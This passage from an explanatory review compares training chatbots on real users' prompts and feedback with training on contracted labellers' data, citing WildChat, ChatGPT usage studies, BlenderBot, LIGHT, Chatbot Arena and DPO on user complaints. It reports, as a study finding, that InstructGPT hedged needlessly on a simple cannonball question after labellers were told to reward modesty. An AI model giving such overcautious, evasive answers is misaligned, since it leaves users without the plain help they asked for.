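| ShareGPT | Users who chose to share | 94 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a comparison site | 70 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 296 | 6.05% |

The message lengths are weak evidence of a gap, because WildChat's average is high partly due to some users pasting in enormous texts, and LMSYS users wrote shorter messages than Dolly's experts did. The difference in flagged messages is clearer. People who write prompts for a training project almost never write abusive or explicit ones, so a developer who relied on Dolly would have almost no examples of how to respond to them. Such messages are probably more common on the two free chatbots than in an ordinary product, but an ordinary product will receive some.

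Crowd contributors did resemble users in how often they wrote in English. It made up 56% of the messages in Open Assistant and 53% in WildChat, so a project that recruits widely can get varied languages without releasing a model.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether each dataset covered the others. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 on the opening prompts of each dataset and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the rest. If a copy trained on dataset A predicts the prompts in dataset B well, A probably contains similar material. For both Open Assistant and ShareGPT, the WildChat copy predicted the prompts better than any copy except the one trained on that dataset. It also came close to the best score on Alpaca and Dolly.

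This matters to the case for the loop because it suggests that a usage log contains most of what people think of when they write training prompts. But the result may be due to size. The researchers trained on 70% of each dataset, and WildChat is much larger than Dolly or Open Assistant, so the copy trained on it probably got far more prompts. They also mapped 10,000 prompts from each dataset, placing similar prompts close together. Using equal samples removes the advantage of size, and WildChat still covered nearly all the ground that the others did, and some that they didn't. However, a two-dimensional map gives only an impression of coverage.

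### How ChatGPT's mix has changed

ChatGPT's logs cover far more people than any research site can attract. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model classified one message from each, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the conversations. The sample excludes minors, people who were not logged in, and users who had opted out of training.

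| Topic | July 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

If we treat everything else as one group, the total variation distance between the two mixes is about 0.19. After reweighting to match the later mix, 10,000 prompts from July 2024 would be about as informative as 7,700 prompts drawn from that mix. Year-old logs therefore lose some value but are still far better than the invented training set above, at least when the topics are this broad. The measured loss would be greater with finer categories.

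The share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the fall to existing users changing what they did, rather than to new kinds of people joining. A developer could not have kept its data current by following the same customers and assuming that their habits were fixed. Total use grew so quickly that the number of work messages still more than tripled over the same period, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

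Requests can also disappear from one product's logs because users have taken them to another. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help declined in ChatGPT partly because programmers moved to coding agents and to tools that call OpenAI's models directly. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in the figure they cite for Anthropic's Claude. They attribute the difference partly to the products having different users and partly to the Claude study covering only work. A developer that trained a coding agent on ChatGPT's prompt distribution would be training it mostly on requests that have nothing to do with programming.

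The mix of uses has kept changing in newer data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, again only from accounts that individuals manage. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in this data coding help has fallen to 4.6% and practical advice is the largest topic, at 28.1%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information-seeking at about one message in five, level with writing, and notes that it has risen less than earlier data showed.

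The two series can't be treated as one. Writing is at 36% for July 2024 in the 2025 paper but 34% in the new data. Information-seeking is at 24% by mid-2025 in the paper, which is higher than the new data's figure for a date more than a year later. A developer who combined the series could mistake a change of method for a change in what people want.

New features can quickly change the mix of requests. When ChatGPT gained better image generation in the spring of 2025, requests involving images and other media rose sharply, then settled at a higher level than before. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another rise, to 7.8% of messages, after the release of a new image model in April 2026. In Brazil and Colombia the share was above 10%. Logs from before these releases would have contained few such requests, even if the developer had sampled them carefully.

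Users also try more kinds of tasks as they gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because a running total of tasks tried can only go up. Still, a log of mostly new users will lack some of what those users ask for later. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, so InstructGPT's training data, which was 96% English, would be a poor match for today's public.

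A developer has reasons not to copy the users' mix of requests exactly. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to judge from users' next messages whether they seemed satisfied. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for chat and self-expression, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. Training in proportion to use would give little weight to the requests that most often leave users dissatisfied. Usage shares also count messages rather than people, and users under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults who gave their age.

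### Labellers' judgements and users' judgements

Even if the training prompts perfectly represent what users send, a gap remains if the people who judge the answers want something different from the people who wrote the prompts. InstructGPT's labellers had to infer what each writer intended, and OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Zhao and colleagues observe that real prompts often leave out what the user wants. One of their examples is "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". The writer might want a checklist, a fair price or a warning. Skipping such prompts avoids bad guesses, but it also makes the training data less representative of what users send.

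Users often reveal the rest of what they want only after seeing an answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a label on a plot's y-axis. A labeller who ranked that plot knowing only the original request might have had no reason to mark it down.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired through the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. To see what the figures imply, suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each labeller independently finds it with probability a. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

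a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 72.6% between labellers then corresponds to each being right about 84% of the time, and 77.3% to each being right about 87% of the time. These accuracy estimates are reassuring only if the labellers' mistakes are independent. If labellers all misread a prompt in the same way, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong. Neither agreement rate measures how often labellers agree with users.

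The same limit applies to another of OpenAI's checks. The researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. So a reward model can learn tastes that labellers share, but the labellers might share them because they had the same employer and instructions.

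Those instructions can lead the model away from what users want. When somebody asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward modesty about what the model knows. The labellers may have followed OpenAI's instructions exactly, but the user still got a worse answer.

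It also isn't always clear whose judgement should count as the user's. OpenAI's customers were often building products for other people, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. When labellers and users disagree, the user is sometimes the one who is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that some of the praise in the LMSYS logs came from users who were encouraging a model to do something harmful.

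The BlenderBot 3 project came closer to a direct comparison when crowdworkers re-judged messages that users had flagged, but flagging a single message is a different task from choosing between two answers. To measure the gap for an assistant, a developer could have labellers and the people who wrote the prompts rank the same answers. If labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time but with the writers only 60% of the time, the 13-point difference would roughly measure how much the labellers had misunderstood the prompts or valued different things from the writers.

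## Experiments comparing user data with contracted data

Users' prompts differ from labellers' prompts, which is a reason to expect user data to help, but only a training experiment can show whether it does. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, ran the most direct experiments between 2019 and 2023. Their chatbots made small talk or played fantasy characters and were far weaker than any current assistant, so the scores are of historical interest. The experimental designs are still useful because the makers of large assistants have published few similar experiments.

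### A chatbot that asked for corrections

Hancock and colleagues started with 131,438 examples of crowdworkers making small talk with each other. Each example paired the conversation so far with the reply a person gave next. To test the chatbot, they mixed the true reply with 19 others drawn at random and counted how often the chatbot ranked the true one first, which random guessing would do 5% of the time.

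After deployment, the chatbot estimated from each incoming message whether its partner was satisfied with its last reply. If so, the system stored the partner's message as a new reply to imitate. If not, the chatbot asked what it should have said instead, and the system stored the answer as a correction. Hancock and colleagues added 60,000 examples of each type to the training data. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when the chatbot had started with only 20,000 of the original examples, but from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with all of them.

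Conventional data raised accuracy the most when equal amounts of each type were added. Starting from 20,000 conventional examples, adding 40,000 more brought accuracy to 39.1%, compared with 36.7% for 40,000 corrections and 34.5% for 40,000 replies to imitate. The conventional data had an advantage because the test conversations were also between pairs of crowdworkers. The argument for the chatbot's own data was that it would cost almost nothing to collect from real users, but the "users" here were paid crowdworkers, so the saving was still hypothetical.

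The experiment also tested whether fresh data is better. One chatbot learned from 40,000 corrections collected in a single batch. For another, the researchers collected 20,000, retrained the chatbot, and then collected 20,000 more about the mistakes it still made. The second did better by 0.4 points, which is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027). The chatbots also learned by imitating the replies of satisfied partners, and fresher replies made no difference. This is what one would expect, since a correction concerns a fault in one version of the chatbot, while a satisfied partner's reply is ordinary conversation. Training on the chatbot's own replies cut accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when partners had seemed happy with them.

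### Three rounds of a fantasy game

The next experiment replaced crowdworkers with people who took part for fun. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes LIGHT, a free text-based game set in a medieval fantasy world. A player and a model each played a character for six turns. An automatic scorer awarded the player stars for staying in character, and a leaderboard encouraged people to keep collecting them. More than 13,000 people played, whereas the original LIGHT dialogues came from 1,052 crowdworkers.

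The researchers trained their models to imitate the human side of each conversation. In the first round the models learned only from the crowdworkers' dialogues. The second round added 50,982 examples from people who had played against the first models, and the third added another 180,010 from people who had played against the second. In the test, the models again had to pick the true reply from 20 candidates.

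| Test conversations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 81.61% | 84.60% | 87.63% |
| Crowdworkers, familiar locations | 87.12% | 87.65% | 87.72% |
| Crowdworkers, new locations | 82.43% | 82.70% | 83.48% |

The six-point rise on players' conversations could have come from more data or from data closer to what players write, since the later models had both. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of examples from each source. The model trained on player data scored 83.59%, and the one trained on crowdsourced data scored 80.63%. Using all the player data, about twice as much, raised the score to 85.95%. An even mixture of both sources did best, at 87.2%, so the crowdworkers' dialogues still helped predict what players would say.

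The three-point difference at equal size is less impressive because the researchers scored these models only on players' conversations where the player had earned at least nine stars. On crowdworkers' conversations, a model trained on players' lines scored 82.3%, about five points less than the crowd-trained model scored on a similar set. The experiment therefore shows that training data works best when it resembles the test data, not that players write better training data in general. For a developer whose product is the game, the results on players' conversations are the ones that matter.

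Players and crowdworkers chose different words. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers, "smiles" nearly 13 times as often, "ur" 93 times as often, and "peasant" half as often. Shuster and colleagues observe that players want adventure, whereas crowdworkers will discuss last year's harvest or taxes. These differences are a small example of the distribution gap, and it is hard to see how anyone could have anticipated them when writing instructions for the crowdworkers.

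The strongest result is that reaching 80.63% accuracy cost more than eight times as much with crowdsourced data as with player data. The researchers paid for advertisements rather than for conversations, which came to a fifth of the crowdsourced price per utterance. Training also took fewer player examples, roughly five for every eight from crowdworkers. For the cost of all the player data, crowdsourcing would have bought only about 77.5% accuracy. These figures include advertising but not the work of building a game that people enjoy, which could easily be the larger expense.

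The improvement had little effect on whether players kept talking to the model. Around 70% started another conversation after finishing one, and adding player data to the training set raised that share by 1.3 points, plus or minus 0.7. Changes unrelated to player data raised it more. Discouraging repetition added 2.6 points, making replies less generic added 2.5, and offering players more choices at the end of a conversation added 3.3. A larger model made fewer mistakes but lowered the share by 3.2 points, probably because people found it more boring. Better accuracy at picking replies is therefore weak evidence that people will like a model more.

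### BlenderBot 3 and 3x

BlenderBot 3 was trained on paid feedback before the public used it. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to propose tasks, attempt them with earlier chatbots, and mark exactly what went wrong, such as a bad search query or a relevant search result that the chatbot had ignored. Retraining on a second round of this feedback improved the results further. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, was also trained on feedback on chatbots with about 3 billion. Crowdworkers rated 64.8% of its responses good, compared with 43.0% for the pretrained model it was built on when that model was given a few worked examples. BlenderBot 3 was trained on other dialogue data too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the feedback alone, but the result suggests that feedback on one model can still be useful for training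 a much larger successor. The researchers doubted that unpaid users would fill in such detailed forms.

The public release produced 353,000 conversations with much simpler feedback, many of them adversarial. When Xu and colleagues tried to train on these logs, the obvious methods mostly failed. They tested each method on a small version of the chatbot and used a reward model to estimate the share of good responses.

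| Data added to training | Responses the reward model scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Existing public dialogue datasets | 82.9% |
| Users' own messages, as text to imitate | 79.0% |
| The chatbot's logged messages, as text to imitate | 84.2% |
| The chatbot's messages, with users' thumbs up or down | 85.1% |
| The chatbot's messages, all labelled by the reward model | 90.4% |

In the rows with good and bad labels, training made the good messages more likely and the bad ones less likely. The last row probably overstates that method's benefit, since the same reward model labelled the training data and graded the result. But the chatbot's answers also came somewhat closer to ones that experts had written, which biased grading alone could not explain. The public datasets are a useful control, since they came from other projects and were used with the same training method. They brought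 no gain, and Xu and colleagues suspect that they were too different from what the chatbot's users were saying.

Paid workers' judgements contributed more to that reward model's accuracy than users' ratings did. A version trained only on users' 94,428 ratings predicted crowdworkers' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy, or 82.0% after the researchers removed ratings from unreliable users. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements, a quarter as many labels, gave 88.8%, and adding the users' ratings raised this only to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also supplied the verdicts in the test, which puts users' ratings at a disadvantage, but the gap is large given how many fewer labels the crowdworkers provided. The users' main contribution was the conversations that the crowdworkers judged.

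Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of responses from the full-sized model, BlenderBot 3x, as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, across 213 conversations without unsafe content. In a small live comparison, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new chatbot's messages and 2.12% of the old one's, so the improvement did not show up only in crowdworkers' ratings. The share of good responses rose to 88.7%, then 90.9%, then 94.4% as the researchers repeated the training and adjusted how they labelled the data, without releasing a new chatbot between steps. Much of the gain therefore came from making better use of one set of logs. The experiment did not include a version trained on an equal number of new conversations with crowdworkers.

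The logs also helped train a classifier for unsafe messages. It scored 51.4 out of 100 on messages from the release when trained on existing datasets, and 98.4 after retraining on annotated logs. The first score is unfairly low because the old classifier had screened the chatbot's messages during the release, so the unsafe ones left in the logs were those it had missed. The retrained classifier did about as well as the old one on three of four older safety datasets, but its score fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on the fourth, a set of adversarial messages.

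### Newer comparisons with offline and synthetic data

Since 2025, researchers have compared users' prompts more often with prompts written by a model than with prompts written by labellers. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took about 454,000 opening prompts from the LMSYS-Chat-1M logs and had recent open models answer them. They compared the result with the Magpie datasets, in which a model wrote both the prompts and the answers. A language model graded the resulting assistants out of ten. When the same model wrote the answers and both datasets had the same number of examples, the assistant trained on users' prompts scored higher, with 6.20 against 5.61 in one test and 6.50 against 5.82 in another.

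The comparison is fairly well controlled, though the researchers selected the best-scoring examples from a pool much larger than they needed, which may have helped. In a broader test of four pretrained models, three did best with users' prompts, while the fourth did better with a Magpie dataset that included follow-up questions. The study also shows that answers become outdated faster than prompts. A model trained on the best of the answers in the 2023 logs scored 4.15, compared with 6.82 when trained on new answers to the same users' prompts.

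The closest thing to a matched comparison for judgements comes from customer support. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support agents at Airbnb rated a model's suggested replies while they dealt with customers, and marked which help documents were relevant. The agents were paid, but unlike ordinary labellers they had a stake in the answer, because they needed a good reply for a real customer. The older method used annotators who worked offline from logs and simulated cases.

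| Training data | Relevant documents found | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.634 | 0.658 |
| Offline annotation | 0.670 | 0.691 |
| Live annotation | 0.708 | 0.713 |

Live annotation scored higher than offline annotation, but the test cases also came from the live data. When the researchers switched off an automatic filter that removed poor annotations, the live data's score for finding documents fell to 0.670, the same as the offline score. If the offline data had not gone through that filter, the filter could account for the whole lead on this measure. Annotating promptly seems to matter little, since agents who annotated after the conversation were about as reliable as those who annotated during it, except at noticing that a document was missing.

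Large companies still pay people to judge responses even when they have plenty of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which have millions of users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven versions internally and released the other eight to the public, and seven of those eight did better than a baseline in live tests. Meta sampled prompts from users' conversations, with no more than 3% from any one character, but the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta ended up using only two of the signals it tried, predicted thumbs-ups and predictions of whether a user would carry on chatting, and used them only to select training examples. BlenderBot 3x divided the work between users and annotators in the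 same way nearly three years earlier.

*WildReward* (2026) suggests that the division may not be permanent. It reports that reward models trained on feedback found in real conversations, with no paid comparisons, match or beat conventional ones on standard tests. One with 4 billion parameters did better than some with 70 billion. However, doing well on standard tests is easier than satisfying a product's users, and a reward model's accuracy only indirectly measures how good an assistant trained with it will be.

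### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a leaderboard that developers care a great deal about. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer gains by training on the site's data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of examples from the Arena. The remaining examples came from a general mixture of instruction, multilingual, mathematics and code data that the AI company Cohere uses.

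| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. An LLM judge compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant of similar size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

Arena data more than doubled the win rate, though Singh and colleagues didn't try to tune the mixture. Most of the gain came from the first 30 percentage points of Arena data, which added 19.2 points to the win rate; the next 40 added 7.2. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of users' prompts, because the answers differed too, and some of the improvement may be in style that the judge favoured. It also doesn't compare users with labellers, because the alternative was a general mixture rather than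 prompts written for the purpose.

Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to the Arena and don't generalise, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Few users ask an assistant multiple-choice exam questions, so a model could get better at nearly everything its users ask and still score the same on MMLU. Finding out whether the gains transfer would require testing the three models on requests from different users, such as those in the WildChat logs. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without gaining exam knowledge, which is reason enough not to treat the leaderboard as a measure of general ability.

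Repeated prompts make this problem worse. In the traffic that Cohere received from the site, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a developer who trained on December's prompts would have seen part of January's test. Training on repeated prompts is reasonable for a product, because a model should be good at what people keep asking, but on a leaderboard it gives an advantage to whoever has the most recent logs.

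### Whether more users bring a lasting advantage

If user data improves models, the developer with the most users should have the best data, build the best model and attract still more users, leaving newcomers further behind. The Arena is a small example of unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Companies could also test several unreleased models at once, and Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. When Cohere went from one test model to three, the proportion of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers, so they have an interest in the matter, but they publish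 their counts.

Unequal access to data matters for long only if extra data keeps helping, and the experiments give mixed evidence on this. In the 2019 chatbot study, the same new examples improved results by 9.4 points for a developer with little data and by 1.6 points for one with a lot. Gains flattened similarly in the Arena experiment. In the LIGHT game, however, accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of player data.

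Newcomers can also use other people's logs. Ma and colleagues, who had no chatbot users of their own, built their dataset from a public release. In *From Real to Synthetic*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) pooled 1.92 million conversations from seven public collections, most of which contained prompts from real people. They kept the 29,000 most demanding prompts and used them as patterns to generate a million new ones from web documents. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the result, had a win rate of 19.15% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests graded by an LLM judge. Meta's own assistant, built on the same pretrained model with more than ten times as much data, had a win rate of 22.57%. The gap was wider on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, where the fine-tuned model scored 57 and Meta's scored 74.

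Public records of what people ask may also be useful in pretraining. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) collected queries from chatbot logs, search engines and forums, and turned them into about 18 million templates with blanks for specific details. They filled the blanks from web documents to make questions, and took the answers largely from the same documents. Models pretrained on these question-answer pairs gave better free-form answers than models pretrained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text.

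These results show that a developer without users can get fairly close to the leaders with outside help. All three teams used models from Meta or Google to write or process their data. They also relied on logs released by others, and public logs go out of date as people's requests change. A company with its own product gets new prompts every day, though Meta trained Llama 2 without them.

A large user base should help most with rare requests. If one message in 100,000 asks for a particular kind of help, a public log of a million messages would contain about ten examples, too few for training or even testing. Chatterji and colleagues' figures for work messages imply that ChatGPT received about 2.65 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a single day's logs would contain about 26,500 examples. No smaller developer could buy such coverage from labellers, because they would first have to think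 of the request. The advantage would last only if models cannot learn to handle rare requests from common ones, and experiments so far have tested average performance, which rare requests barely affect.

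## Experiments on learning from users' replies and ratings

Few users press a rating button, but many tell a chatbot what was wrong with its last answer. These replies can explain a problem in detail, unlike a thumbs-down. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models can learn from such replies. But the results depend heavily on deciding which replies to trust, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from what users said.

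### From a reply to a training example

Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe for twelve people and the model gives one that serves six. The user replies that this only feeds six, and that the cake mustn't contain nuts.

The developer first has to detect that the reply is feedback. A language model reads the conversation and classifies each user message after the first as either a comment on the previous answer or a new request. A question about which icing goes well with the cake, for example, would be a new request.

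The model then classifies the feedback into five types, which Liu and colleagues take from earlier work: the user rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, asks for missing information, or praises the answer. The type matters because a user who replies only "wrong" gives the developer much less information than one who replies that the recipe serves too few people.

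The developer also has to decide whether the feedback applies to everyone or only to this user. Anyone who asks for a cake for twelve wants it to feed twelve, but the part about nuts applies only to this user, who hadn't mentioned them before. Training on that part of the reply would teach the model to leave nuts out of other people's cakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model make this decision for complaints from real conversations. It judged only 47.9% of them relevant to other users, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments.

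A model then receives the request, the old recipe and the complaint about portions, and writes a new recipe that reads as if it had been the first answer. This gives the developer a preference comparison without a labeller, in which the new recipe is preferred to the old one as an answer to the original request.

The simplest way to use the pair is supervised fine-tuning on the new recipe. Many recent experiments instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on both answers and needs no separate reward model during training. It minimises

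−log σ(β [log(π(new) / π₀(new)) − log(π(old) / π₀(old))]).

Here π(new) is the probability the model now gives the new recipe as an answer to the request, π₀(new) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant the developer chooses. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the new recipe and halves that of the old one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

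### How much feedback conversations contain

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, even for the same logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% retried an earlier request with some new detail or comment. Opening messages can't be feedback, and excluding them raises the share to about 36%. *WildReward* classified 10,000 WildChat replies more strictly and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear view. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted feedback in 30 of the second messages.

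The sample of 34 is tiny, but most of the variation probably comes from different definitions. A user who adds a detail to a request may be correcting the model or may have just thought of the detail. Careful readers disagree about this to some extent, and automatic detection can be much less reliable. On fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. *WildReward* used a newer model and reports few errors in a hand-checked sample.

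Across the studies, users rarely praise an answer and complain much more often, especially in long conversations. Jin and colleagues counted 83% of messages after the fifth turn as further attempts with feedback. Developers therefore learn mostly what was wrong, and have to produce the right answer some other way.

### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues doubt that the content of complaints helps much in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, one from the original request alone and one that also drew on the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On the LMSYS logs, it scored the complaint-informed answer higher 19% of the time when given only the original request. When also given the complaint, it did so 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

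They also fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short hand-written questions, with answers scored out of ten, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both tests. The table gives the results for prompts from WildChat.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
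|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised in light of the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained Mistral came from imitating a stronger model, whatever the prompts. Using the complaints gave the best results on short questions but by far the worst on detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. The cake example suggests a related cause. Liu and colleagues did not remove complaints that applied to only one user, and if about half were of that kind, the models were trained on thousands of answers that included things nobody had asked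 for.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. An automatic grader that could see the complaint judged whether each revision addressed it. Including the complaint raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

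A separate LLM judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, as in most published tests, and usually chose the one made without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

| Revising model and cases | Judge chose revision with feedback | Judge chose revision without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
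| Large, all real cases | 32.5% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Large, 215 decisive cases | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Small, all real cases | 35.0% | 51.8% | 13.2% |
| Small, 274 decisive cases | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

If the grader was right about which revisions fixed the problem, the judge missed the correct answer in about half to two-thirds of the decisive cases. But the human check on the grader was weak. People and the grader judged 63 of the real revisions, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

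κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if the people and the grader had each approved 70% of the revisions, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 68%. A grader that differs from people this often will wrongly put many cases in the decisive group.

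The table gives another reason for doubt. For the large model, the judge chose the revision with feedback about as often in the decisive cases (34.0%) as in all cases (32.5%). The judge may have failed to recognise real corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues believe, but the same pattern would appear if the grader's labels were largely uninformative. The grader may also have favoured revisions with feedback, because it checked whether a revision did what the complaint asked, and only one of the two revisers was given the complaint. A revision that followed a mistaken complaint still counted as a success.

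A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and inserted errors, such as swapping one software library for another, so they knew what a correct fix looked like. Here the grader agreed well with people (kappa 0.81). Feedback that gave the solution raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 49% to 81%. Even feedback that said only that something was wrong helped a little. The judge chose the correct revision in 55% of the decisive cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. LLM judges clearly miss real corrections, especially ones that a strong model could not find for itself, but it is uncertain how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

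This weakens Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers more than their training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade both of their benchmarks in the same way. A general bias against answers informed by feedback should have lowered the MT-Bench scores too, but most of them rose. Asking the original users whether the revised answers satisfied them would be a better test than either team ran.

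### Training on complaints, satisfaction scores and edits

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open assistant, on WildChat requests in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote its answers in response to users' complaints and learned from the pairs of original and rewritten answers through DPO. In the second, it wrote 64 answers to each request and learned from the best and worst, which a reward model picked. The reward model also received a summary of what the user had seemed to like in earlier conversations. Each method had a control that used the same procedure without the information about the user.

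| Training | Win rate on real users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Reward without the user summary | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4% |
| Reward with the user summary | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3% |

The first column comes from an LLM judge that compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and was meant to judge as the particular user would. On these requests, rewriting raised the win rate by 19.5 points, of which the complaints accounted for only 5.7. Information about users made almost no difference on the two standard tests, which don't involve a particular user. This fits the view that much of what people say in reply concerns their own needs. Ten human participants also preferred both trained models to the original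 in nearly three-quarters of comparisons, but this result doesn't show how much the complaints contributed.

Most of the gain came from filtering rather than from the users' complaints. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a conventional reward model scored below the original answer, then removed other low-quality examples. The rewriting method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filtering and 2.5 points without it. The method therefore still depends on a separately trained model of human preferences.

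*WildReward* tries to remove that dependence by training the reward model itself on users' replies. Its researchers had a language model label each reply as a rejection, a correction, positive engagement or clear satisfaction, which they numbered from 1 to 4, and dropped replies that were still unclear. This left about 186,000 examples. They counted building on an answer as mild approval, since explicit praise was so rare. The reward model estimates the probability that satisfaction exceeds each level, and its score is

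R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10, the answer scores 2.75. Such a score means roughly the same thing for different prompts, unlike the scores of a reward model trained only on comparisons.

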